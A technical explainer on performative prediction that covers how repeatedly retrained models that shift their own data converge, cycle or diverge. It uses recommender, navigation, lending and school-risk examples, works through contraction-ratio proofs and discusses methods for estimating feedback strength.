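# Stability of Repeated Retraining When a Deployed Model Changes Its Own Data

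## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past data, that turns what an organization knows about a case into a forecast. Standard machine learning assumes that the forecast does not affect the data, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Forecasts about people often violate this assumption, because people see them or somebody acts on them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative, and performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies them.

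Organizations usually handle changing data by retraining. They collect recent data, fit a new model, deploy it and repeat the process. If the deployed model helps change the data, this creates a feedback loop in which each model affects the data used to train the next. One question is whether the models eventually settle. If the organization requires every model to meet a constraint, such as a fairness rule or a limit on harm, another question is whether the constraint still holds after people respond to the model and once the models have settled.

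### Recommended videos and recommended roads

A video platform predicts how much each visitor will like each video and displays the highest-scoring ones prominently. Visitors tend to watch the videos they are shown, so a high prediction helps make itself true, and the viewing records then seem to confirm the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, use this as their example of a self-fulfilling prediction.

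Recommendations do change what people watch, but a simple comparison of users who receive them with users who do not overstates the effect. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model of choice to the viewing of two million Netflix users. They estimate that showing a title to the average user triples the chance that the user watches it. This basic effect of exposure explains only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between users who receive a recommendation and average users who do not. Another 51.3% arises because the recommender picks people who were already inclined to watch, and 41.9% because a recommendation influences those people more than it would the average user. A viewing log therefore mixes taste with the recommender's influence, and a model that is simply refitted to the log cannot separate the two.

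A randomized experiment comes closer to showing the whole loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a random tenth of its users, ending the boost for each user once one clip had appeared. Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think the recommender had rarely shown celebrity content to some people who would have liked it, and so had collected little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign produced that data, and later recommendations gave related content more weight. Random assignment is strong evidence that the boost caused the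 rise in use. It is plausible that retraining made the rise persist, but the researchers inferred this from what appeared in people's feeds afterwards.

Navigation apps provide the opposite case. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up, so the prediction is self-defeating. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) describes an error that gives some idea of how many drivers follow the advice. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 trunk road as closed and sent its traffic down a single-track country road, and residents of three villages could not get out of their homes. That error came from a false report of a closure, and evidence on the ordinary effect of correct software comes mainly from simulation. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi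 and colleagues, 2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome and found that traffic converged on fewer roads as more drivers used the apps. Route diversity fell by up to 14% when every driver used them. Emissions fell while few drivers used the apps, but beyond a threshold that differed by city and service, the benefit shrank, vanished or reversed.

Self-defeating predictions can also cause oscillations. In the mathematical model in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020), widespread use of routing apps makes drivers switch back and forth between highways. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) attributes similar oscillations to outdated information. Drivers all react at once to earlier traffic conditions and overshoot. When the delay is short enough, the flow stays steady. Retraining also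 involves such a delay, because each new model is fitted to behavior that the previous model caused.

People sometimes use a prediction to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. The next model is fitted to these results, so it may rate similar students as likely to graduate.

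### Forecasts that change outcomes: the early debate

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies revived the issue, and a formal reply followed in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. The same year, Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

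A public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or positive at ŷ = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and zero or negative at ŷ = 1, because no outcome is above 1. The difference must therefore be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

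This shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster also has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this would require knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In richer settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

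Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that agree on average with the outcomes they bring about, even where R jumps, provided that the forecaster may randomize. The paper also shows that even perfect agreement on average does not guarantee a good forecast. Such a forecast can explain none of the variation between people, while a different forecast has a much smaller error on the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

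### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) moved the question into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A data point, z, is typically a person's features together with an outcome. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on z.

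The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that arise once θ is in use. Data collected from D(θ) after people have responded to the model are called the induced data of θ. The map covers changes in both features and outcomes, so it also describes loan applicants who change their payment habits to look safer. The basic map has no memory, meaning that people respond to a model in the same way regardless of which models came before it. This is a strong assumption, and work on gradual adaptation drops it.

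Repeated retraining, also called repeated risk minimization, fits each new model to the data that the previous one induced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θₜ)

Here E stands for the average, "argmin" for the value of θ that makes this average smallest, and z ~ D(θₜ) means that z comes from D(θₜ). A stable point θₛ is a model that retraining returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to its own induced data:

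θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θₛ)

An optimal point θₒ has the lowest loss of all models once each model's own effect on the data counts:

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ)

The last two formulas differ only in the argument of D. The definition of a stable point compares all models on the data induced by the stable model, while the definition of an optimal point evaluates each model on the data it would itself induce. Stability is therefore easy to check by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality would require knowing what data every other model would induce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they believe, although a better model may exist elsewhere.

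A stable point does not always exist. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast between 0 and 1 where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Every forecast is wrong, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The continuity assumption of 1954 rules out this jump in the outcome at ½.

### A running example with one number

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the predicted average time in minutes that visitors spend watching a video. The platform gives the video a better position when θ is higher, so the actual average watch time is a + bθ, where a is the average when the prediction is zero and b is the extra watch time caused by each predicted minute. The spread of individual watch times around this average does not depend on θ. The loss for a visitor with watch time y is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)².

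The slope of the average loss with respect to θ is θ minus the average of y. It is zero when θ equals that average, so the best fit is simply the mean of the induced data. Retraining replaces θ with

θ′ = a + bθ

and the model stops changing when θ = a + bθ, which gives the stable point a/(1 − b) for any b other than 1. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5, and start from θ = 0. Visitors watch for 1 minute on average, so the next model is 1. Under that model they watch for 1.5 minutes, so the next is 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and the sequence approaches 2. The distance to 2 halves at every step. At the stable point the prediction is exactly right on average, and yet half of the viewing it predicts is viewing that it caused.

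A negative b gives the self-defeating case. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the models are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, alternating above and below the stable point of 2/3. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes the same recursion for whole prediction functions, again with watch time as the illustration. In that analysis, a corresponds to a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video.

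In this example the stable point is also optimal. The model shifts the average of the data but not the scatter, so the best it can do is predict the average correctly. The stable and optimal points differ once a model can make outcomes easier to predict, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose a feature X is either +1 or −1, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + (0.1 + 0.2θ)X, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Under squared error, retraining gives θ′ = 0.1 + 0.2θ, the same recursion as before, with the stable point at 0.125. The optimal point is about 0.167. There the model overstates the coin's bias, but it also makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because the loss falls when the model makes outcomes more predictable. Steering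 lowers the loss only from 0.2344 to 0.2333 in the coin example, but the size of the gain is not the main concern when a platform steers what people watch.

### Sensitivity, curvature and the contraction ratio

To say in general how strongly a model moves its data, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth of the same total weight. W₁ is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The sensitivity ε of a distribution map is the smallest number for which

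W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between their parameters. In the running example a change of one unit in θ slides the whole pile by |b|, so ε = |b|.

Some results use total variation instead of W₁, and then write the sensitivity as L. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It doesn't depend on how far anything moves, so a loop's response can be small by one measure and large by the other. If every visitor watches for exactly 2 minutes under one model and 2.01 under another, W₁ is 0.01, while total variation is 1, its maximum. If instead one visitor in a hundred goes from 2 minutes to 202 and the rest don't change, total variation is 0.01 and W₁ is 2.

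The loss also affects how far a shift in the data moves the next model. Smoothness, β, means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ. Strong convexity, γ, means that the loss, as a function of θ, curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola ½γθ². A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. This bound is the contraction ratio, ρ, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever ρ is below 1.

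The loss ½(y − θ)² has slope θ − y with respect to θ. This slope changes by one unit for each unit change in y or θ, so β = γ = 1 and ρ = |b|. (Without the factor ½, both constants would be 2 and their ratio would be the same.) When b = 0.5, the general bound is exact because the distance to the stable point halves with each retraining.

A ratio below 1 guarantees that repeated retraining converges, but not that the deployed models satisfy a constraint. Suppose the platform must keep average viewing of the video under 1.6 minutes and checks each new model against the latest data. The model θ = 1.5 passes because average viewing in its training data is 1.5 minutes. Deploying it raises the average to 1.75 minutes, which is over the limit, and at the stable point the average is 2 minutes.

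## Measuring how strongly a deployed model moves the data

The slope b is given in the running example, so the contraction ratio is easy to compute. A real platform has to estimate b. Sensitivity is a maximum over all pairs of models, but the platform only has data from the models it has deployed. If two deployed models differ by one unit and average viewing differs by half a minute, ε is at least 0.5, but it could be larger because the platform has not tried every pair. Measurements therefore give a lower bound on sensitivity, while the convergence guarantee requires an upper bound. Deriving an upper bound from the data requires an assumption about how people respond. For instance, the platform can fit a mathematical model of the distribution map to the data, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this adds estimation error.

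### Which change to compare with which distance

The sensitivity ε, which is based on parameters and the Wasserstein distance, works well when the model has few parameters and the form of the response is known. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives an example in which people game a scoring rule. A person can change their features x, and their payoff is the score θ·x minus c times the squared distance moved. The best choice is to shift x by θ/(2c). Everyone shifts by the same amount, so ε = 1/(2c), and halving c doubles the sensitivity. This gives an upper bound without any experiment, provided that people behave this way and the organization knows c.

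The value of ε also depends on how engineers parameterize the model. Suppose the video platform stores φ = 10θ instead of θ. A unit change in φ changes θ by a tenth of a unit, so ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05 even though the loop is unchanged. The ratio β/γ rises from 1 to 10, so the contraction ratio stays at 0.5. An estimate of ε is therefore of little use unless the loss and parameterization are also given.

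Neural networks make this problem worse, because two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions, and people usually respond to the predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore treat the data distribution as a function of the predictor f itself. They require

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The chi-squared divergence, χ², takes the difference between the two probabilities of each data point, squares it, divides by the probability under D(f), and adds up the results.

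With this definition, the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters, a condition that neural networks violate. It only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is, and have a bounded slope. But the data must meet stricter conditions. The divergence is infinite if one model induces data that never occur under the other, as in the earlier example of 2 and 2.01 minutes. The mix of cases also must not change too much between models. Averaging the squared difference between two predictors over either model's population must give results within a fixed factor of each other.

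Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation because it limits the change in the probability of every event. This suits a constraint such as "at most 5% of visitors watch for more than three hours". A small Wasserstein distance does not protect such a constraint, since a slight shift can move many people over the limit. However, total variation depends on how much people differ from one another. If watch times in the running example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and b = 0.5, then L is about 0.2. With a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes, L is about 2, even though retraining halves the distance to the stable point in both cases.

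### An upper bound for a lending threshold

Sometimes the way an organization uses its model is enough to derive an upper bound. Mahrous and Di Pietro consider a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score X, between 0 and 1, is at least θ. Let Y = 1 if the applicant later keeps up with repayments on their debts, and 0 otherwise. A loan changes the probability of Y = 1 by λ. This effect is positive if the money tides the applicant over and negative if the extra debt is too much. Then

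P(Y = 1 | X = x) = g₀(x) + λ·1[x ≥ θ]

where g₀(x) is the probability without a loan, and 1[x ≥ θ] equals 1 for applicants who get a loan and 0 for the others.

Now let the bank raise the threshold from θ to θ′, and assume that the scores themselves do not change. Applicants below θ get no loan either way, and applicants at θ′ or above get one either way, so their outcomes stay the same. For those in between, the probability of Y = 1 changes by λ. The total variation between two yes-or-no outcomes whose probabilities differ by λ is |λ|, so the whole distribution moves by |λ| times the share of applicants in between. If the density of scores is nowhere higher than B, that share is at most B|θ − θ′|. Hence

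TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ |λ|B|θ − θ′|

and the sensitivity L is at most λB when loans help repayment, or |λ|B in general. With λ = 0.1 and B = 2, it is at most 0.2. Raising the threshold by 0.05 then reverses the decision for at most 10% of applicants and changes the outcome for at most 1%.

The bank can estimate B from its applications, and λ by making random decisions for some applicants near the threshold. But the bound covers the outcomes of all applicants, and a bank often sees repayment only on the loans it made. In its records, applicants between the two thresholds go from having an outcome to having none, which is a complete change for them. The bound on L for the recorded data is therefore B instead of |λ|B, or 2 instead of 0.2 in the example.

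### Feedback strength from three consecutive models

If the response is linear, a platform can work out the feedback from its own retraining history. Hardt, who also proves convergence results for retraining with a penalty on large predictions, shows that three consecutive models are enough. In the running example, θ₁ = a + bθ₀ and θ₂ = a + bθ₁. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes a:

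θ₂ − θ₁ = b(θ₁ − θ₀)

The models θ₀ = 0, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1.5 give b = (1.5 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0.5. Then a = θ₁ − bθ₀ = 1, and the stable point is a/(1 − b) = 2. The platform can deploy the model θ = 2 immediately instead of approaching it through further retraining, which would next give 1.75 and 1.875.

The calculation works even when retraining diverges. With a = 5 and b = −1.5, retraining from 2.4 gives 1.4 and then 2.9, and the swings keep growing. The successive differences are −1 and 1.5, so their ratio gives b = −1.5. Then a = 1.4 + 1.5 × 2.4 = 5, and the stable point is 5/2.5 = 2, which retraining would never reach from 2.4.

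Hardt extends the method to whole prediction functions. If feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the platform can compute a separate ratio for each kind of video. It needs more data if promoting one video also takes viewers away from another. In a linear model with d parameters, each parameter may then affect every other, so the platform has to observe d independent changes and the change that follows each one. That takes at least d + 2 consecutive models, or 102 for a model with 100 parameters.

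Hardt's result also assumes enough data to make sampling error negligible. If the models are 0, 1 and 1.5 minutes, an error of 0.05 minutes in the third raises the estimate of b only from 0.5 to 0.55. Near the stable point, the models might be 1.875, 1.9375 and 1.96875, and the same error raises the estimate from 0.5 to 1.3. The first few rounds are therefore the most informative, and a platform that has already settled may have to change its model on purpose to learn anything about the feedback.

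### Separating outside drift from the model's own effect

Viewing habits also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes performative drift, which the model causes, from intrinsic drift, which comes from other sources, and notes that both can occur together. If a and b can change between rounds, the subtraction leaves two extra terms:

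θ₂ − θ₁ = b₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + (b₁ − b₀)θ₀ + (a₁ − a₀)

If b stays at 0.5 but the video becomes more popular and a rises from 1 to 1.3 after the first retraining, the models are 0, 1 and 1.8. The ratio is 0.8 and the calculated stable point is 5, but the true one is now 2.6. The same three models would appear if there were no feedback and a rose from 1 to 1.8. A change in the strength of the feedback also makes the ratio misleading. If θ starts at 1, a stays at 1, and b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first retraining, the models are 1, 1.5 and 1.9. The ratio is again 0.8, which is higher than either value of b.

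A fourth model offers a partial check, because the ratio stays the same if a and b are constant. But drift can also keep the ratio constant. For example, without feedback, the ratio is 0.8 twice in a row if a takes the values 1, 1.8 and 2.44.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the two sources into one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

A share αₜ of the data comes from a distribution Pₜ that changes over time but does not respond to the model. This share weakens the feedback, reducing the contraction ratio to (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ, but the stable point now moves whenever Pₜ does. If α is constant, the stable point moves in one round by at most αβ/(γ − (1 − α)εβ) times the Wasserstein distance between Pₜ and Pₜ₊₁.

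In the running example, suppose half the visitors arrive through links on other sites, so the platform's ranking does not affect them. The feedback falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If these visitors start watching for 0.3 minutes longer, the stable point rises by 0.5 × 0.3/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2 minutes, which equals the bound. Lee and Zrnic treat α as part of the problem rather than estimating it from data. A platform that records where its visitors come from might be able to estimate it, but in many settings nobody can tell which people the model has influenced.

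Running two models at the same time avoids this difficulty. Suppose the platform deploys θ = 1 for a random half of its visitors and θ = 2 for the other half, while a is 1.3. The two halves watch for 1.8 and 2.3 minutes on average. The difference of 0.5 is b, whatever the value of a. Lee and Zrnic use a similar split to search for the optimal point. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines the retraining effect as the change in the average outcome when a retrained model replaces the old one. It shows that data collected under the old model do not determine this effect without a randomized deployment, further assumptions, or measurements of variables that carry the model's influence, such as the treatment each person received.

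A random split relies on the two halves not affecting each other. Drivers who follow different navigation models still share the same roads, so comparing their travel times would miss much of the congestion that each model causes.

### How much the order of search results matters

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a randomized experiment on search engines without access to the engines. Their browser extension rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing the arrangement at random for each query. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants used it in their everyday searches and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

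The first ordinary result normally received 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second, its share fell by 19 percentage points, to 24%. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 points, a loss of well over half its clicks. The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. But in its antitrust case over Google Shopping, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom.

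The study aimed to measure performative power, the largest average change in people's behavior that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. An experiment with a few rearrangements gives a lower bound on it. *Performative Power* (2022) had derived a bound from a non-randomized study of search advertising. In that study, moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21% of the second slot's click rate.

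In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks alone, the clicks would therefore support almost any order it started with. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call all the tested rankings close to stable. Relevance also mattered, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

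These figures measure how clicks respond to a ranking, which is only part of the feedback loop. Estimating ε also requires knowing how often a small change in the model's scores reorders the page. If two results are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them and shift 19% of the clicks on that query. Over many queries, the effect depends on the number of near-ties, just as the lending bound depends on how many applicants are close to the threshold.

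### Graduation forecasts and jumps at a cutoff

Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts each student's probability of graduating on time and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to help high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the label changes what happens to students. It used regression discontinuity, which compares students just on either side of a cutoff, who should be nearly alike except for the label. A student is high-risk if the predicted probability plus a margin of about 0.03 is below 0.785. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of this cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate label instead of a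 low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a useful effect or with none.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite this study as showing that graduation rates jump at the cutoff, a stronger claim than the intervals support. They also argue that decisions based on a cutoff make the distribution map discontinuous. For an individual student, a real jump would indeed rule out any finite sensitivity. A change in the prediction that crossed the cutoff, however small, would change the probability of graduating by 4.8 points, so the ratio of the second change to the first would have no upper limit.

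The population as a whole can still respond smoothly, as in the lending example. About 6% of Wisconsin students fall in the moderate band, which is about 0.06 wide, so each 0.01 of the score near the cutoff contains roughly 1% of students. In a grade of some 65,000, moving the high-risk line by 0.01 would relabel about 650 students. If the estimate of 4.8 points is right, this would change whether about 31 of them graduate on time. That corresponds to an L of only about 0.05 for changes in the line.

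The population has no finite sensitivity if a jump affects many people at once. If 5% of students had exactly the same score, moving the line past that score would relabel them all, so an arbitrarily small change in the model could shift the data by a fixed amount. The forecast from the previous section, whose outcome flips at ½, is the extreme case because the whole population jumps together.

The answer also depends on the choice of distance. Under the chi-squared condition of Mofakhami and colleagues, a cutoff rules out a finite ε even when scores are spread out evenly. If every prediction shifts by a small amount δ, the share of students who cross the line and the divergence are both proportional to δ. The condition compares the divergence with δ², so the ratio grows without limit as δ shrinks. Gaming can also rule out a finite sensitivity under the Wasserstein distance. *Alternative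 Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) considers people who move exactly to a decision boundary if the cost is low enough and otherwise stay put. It gives a one-dimensional example in which the resulting distribution map has no finite sensitivity, although the sensitivity is finite when costs are linear and the population is evenly spread. Without a finite sensitivity, the guarantee based on the contraction ratio does not apply.

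## Testing whether full retraining converges, cycles or diverges

An organization that has an upper bound ε on sensitivity can compute the contraction ratio ρ = εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ρ is below 1, and their short proof also shows how fast.

### Why a ratio below 1 is enough

Let G(θ) be the best fit to the data induced by θ, so that retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Suppose an organization could start from either of two models, θ or φ, and retrain once. The central step of the proof is that

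‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖

so retraining brings the two models closer together if ρ is below 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simplified argument. It bounds a single quantity from below and from above, namely the slope of the average loss at the model G(φ), measured on the data induced by θ.

Strong convexity gives the lower bound. On these data the slope is zero at the best fit, G(θ), and elsewhere its size is at least γ times the distance from G(θ). At G(φ), its size is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

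Smoothness and sensitivity give the upper bound. The slope of the expected loss at G(φ) is zero on the data induced by φ, and shifting the data from D(φ) to D(θ) changes that slope by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Together, the two bounds give γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality above. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, its slope need not be zero, but a similar argument gives the same result.)

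The rest is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any map that shrinks all distances by a factor below 1. If the first retraining changes the model by c, the next changes it by at most ρc, the one after by at most ρ²c, and so on. These changes add up to at most c/(1 − ρ), so the models approach a limit. Retraining leaves this limit unchanged, which makes it a stable point. There cannot be a second one, because retraining would have to leave both points where they are and also bring them closer together. Comparing each model with the stable point θₛ then gives the speed:

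‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the distance shrinks by the same factor every round.

### How many retrainings it takes

To be sure of getting within a distance δ of the stable point, an organization needs at most

log(‖θ₀ − θₛ‖/δ) / log(1/ρ)

retrainings, rounded up. In the running example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first model is 2 minutes away from the stable point, and it takes 8 retrainings to get within 0.01 minutes. From the same distance, it takes 51 retrainings if ρ is 0.9 and 528 if ρ is 0.99. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, a loop with a ratio of 0.99 would take more than a decade to settle, and the population would probably change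 in the meantime.

The organization does not know θₛ, but it can measure how much the model changed in the last round. The distance from the current model to θₛ is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times that change. This factor is 1 for ρ = 0.5 and 9 for ρ = 0.9. A small difference between two consecutive models is therefore weak evidence that retraining has nearly converged, unless ρ is known to be well below 1.

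These calculations assume that the organization knows each induced distribution exactly. With a fixed number of observations per round, the model keeps changing from round to round. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculated the remaining error for a model that shifts the average of its data, as in the running example. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of s and each round uses N of them, the squared distance to the stable point averages s²/(N(1 − b²)) in the long run. With s = 1 minute, N = 100 and b = 0.5, the typical error is about 0.12 minutes, slightly more than the 0.1 minutes from sampling alone. With b = 0.9 it is 0.23 minutes, because more of each sampling error carries over into the next round's data and the error takes longer to fade.

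Mahrous and Di Pietro reduce this error by averaging the later models. An average that started too early would still depend heavily on the first model, so they wait for a period proportional to 1/(1 − ρ) before they start averaging.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

The forecast that flips at ½ has no finite sensitivity, and retraining it never converges. Perdomo and colleagues constructed further examples where sensitivity is finite but one of the other conditions fails.

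Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can cause a permanent cycle. Suppose that θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, with ε and β positive. Because the loss is linear in θ, the best fit is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative. Deploying θ = 1 makes y positive, so retraining gives θ = −1, which makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1 again. The point θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting value, even if ε is 0.001. If the loss were strongly convex, a small enough change in y could not move the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

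The example without smoothness uses the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + ½γ(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. The first term decreases as yθ falls to −1 and is constant below that, while the second is smallest at θ = 1. If C is large enough, the best fit is the θ closest to 1 with yθ ≤ −1. With ε = 0.1, the model θ = 2 gives y = 0.2, so the next model is θ = −5. That gives y = −0.5, and the next model is θ = 2 again. The loss has a kink where yθ = −1, so a tiny change in y can change its slope by a fixed amount, and no finite β exists.

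The running example with a = 1 is the counterexample for a ratio of 1 or more. If b = 1, every retraining adds one minute, so there is no stable point. If b is above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining moves the model away from it.

### Reading the pattern from the models

In the running example, each retraining multiplies the gap between the model and the stable point by exactly b, including its sign:

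θₜ − θₛ = bᵗ(θ₀ − θₛ)

The table shows five values of b. In each row, a is 2(1 − b), so the stable point is 2 minutes, and the first model's value is 3 minutes.

| b | First five models (minutes) | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.13, 2.06 | approaches 2 steadily |
| −0.8 | 3, 1.2, 2.64, 1.49, 2.41 | approaches 2 from alternating sides |
| −1 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | repeats a two-step cycle |
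| −1.2 | 3, 0.8, 3.44, 0.27, 4.07 | swings ever more widely |
| 1.2 | 3, 3.2, 3.44, 3.73, 4.07 | runs away in one direction |

The contraction ratio is |b|, so it is 1.2 in both of the last two rows and does not distinguish a self-defeating prediction from a self-fulfilling one. The sign of successive changes does, because it alternates when the prediction is self-defeating and stays the same when it is self-fulfilling.

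Neither kind of divergence can continue forever, because viewers have limited time. Suppose that the response with b = 1.2 holds for predictions between 1 and 3 minutes, and that average viewing stays at 0.8 minutes for lower predictions and 3.2 minutes for higher ones. A model that starts slightly above 2 climbs to 3.2 and stays there, while one that starts slightly below 2 falls to 0.8. Retraining now converges from every starting point, although ρ is still 1.2. But there are three stable points (0.8, 2 and 3.2), and the first prediction determines whether the video becomes a hit. With viewing limited to the same range and b = −1.2, the growing swings become a permanent cycle between 3.2 and 0.8.

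A ratio above 1 therefore removes the guarantee but does not prove that retraining diverges. The data may respond much less to parameter changes around the models that retraining reaches than elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that a stable point exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters have a limited range. But retraining may not find it, and Farina and Perdomo point to a proof that for ratios clearly above 1, finding a stable point can be computationally intractable for any method.

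### Loops with several parameters

A model with several parameters may settle in one direction and diverge in another. Suppose the platform predicts watch times for two videos, so that θ and a are each a pair of numbers, and retraining gives

θ′ = a + Bθ

The four entries of the matrix B are the effects of each prediction on the viewing of each video. Multiplying an eigenvector of B by B scales it by a number, its eigenvalue λ. Along the direction of that eigenvector, the loop behaves like the running example with b = λ. Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues have an absolute value below 1.

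Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which produce longer cycles. Suppose each predicted minute for video A adds 0.9 minutes to the viewing of B, because B is a sequel, while each predicted minute for B takes 0.9 minutes away from A. Neither prediction affects its own video. If the prediction for A starts 1 minute too high, the next round puts B 0.9 minutes too high. Then A is 0.81 minutes too low, then B is 0.73 minutes too low, and then A is 0.66 minutes too high. The eigenvalues are 0.9i and −0.9i. Their absolute value is 0.9, so the error shrinks to 0.9 times its size each round. Their angle is 90 degrees, so the error takes four rounds to return to the same video with the same sign. A negative eigenvalue has an angle of 180 degrees, so the error changes sign every round.

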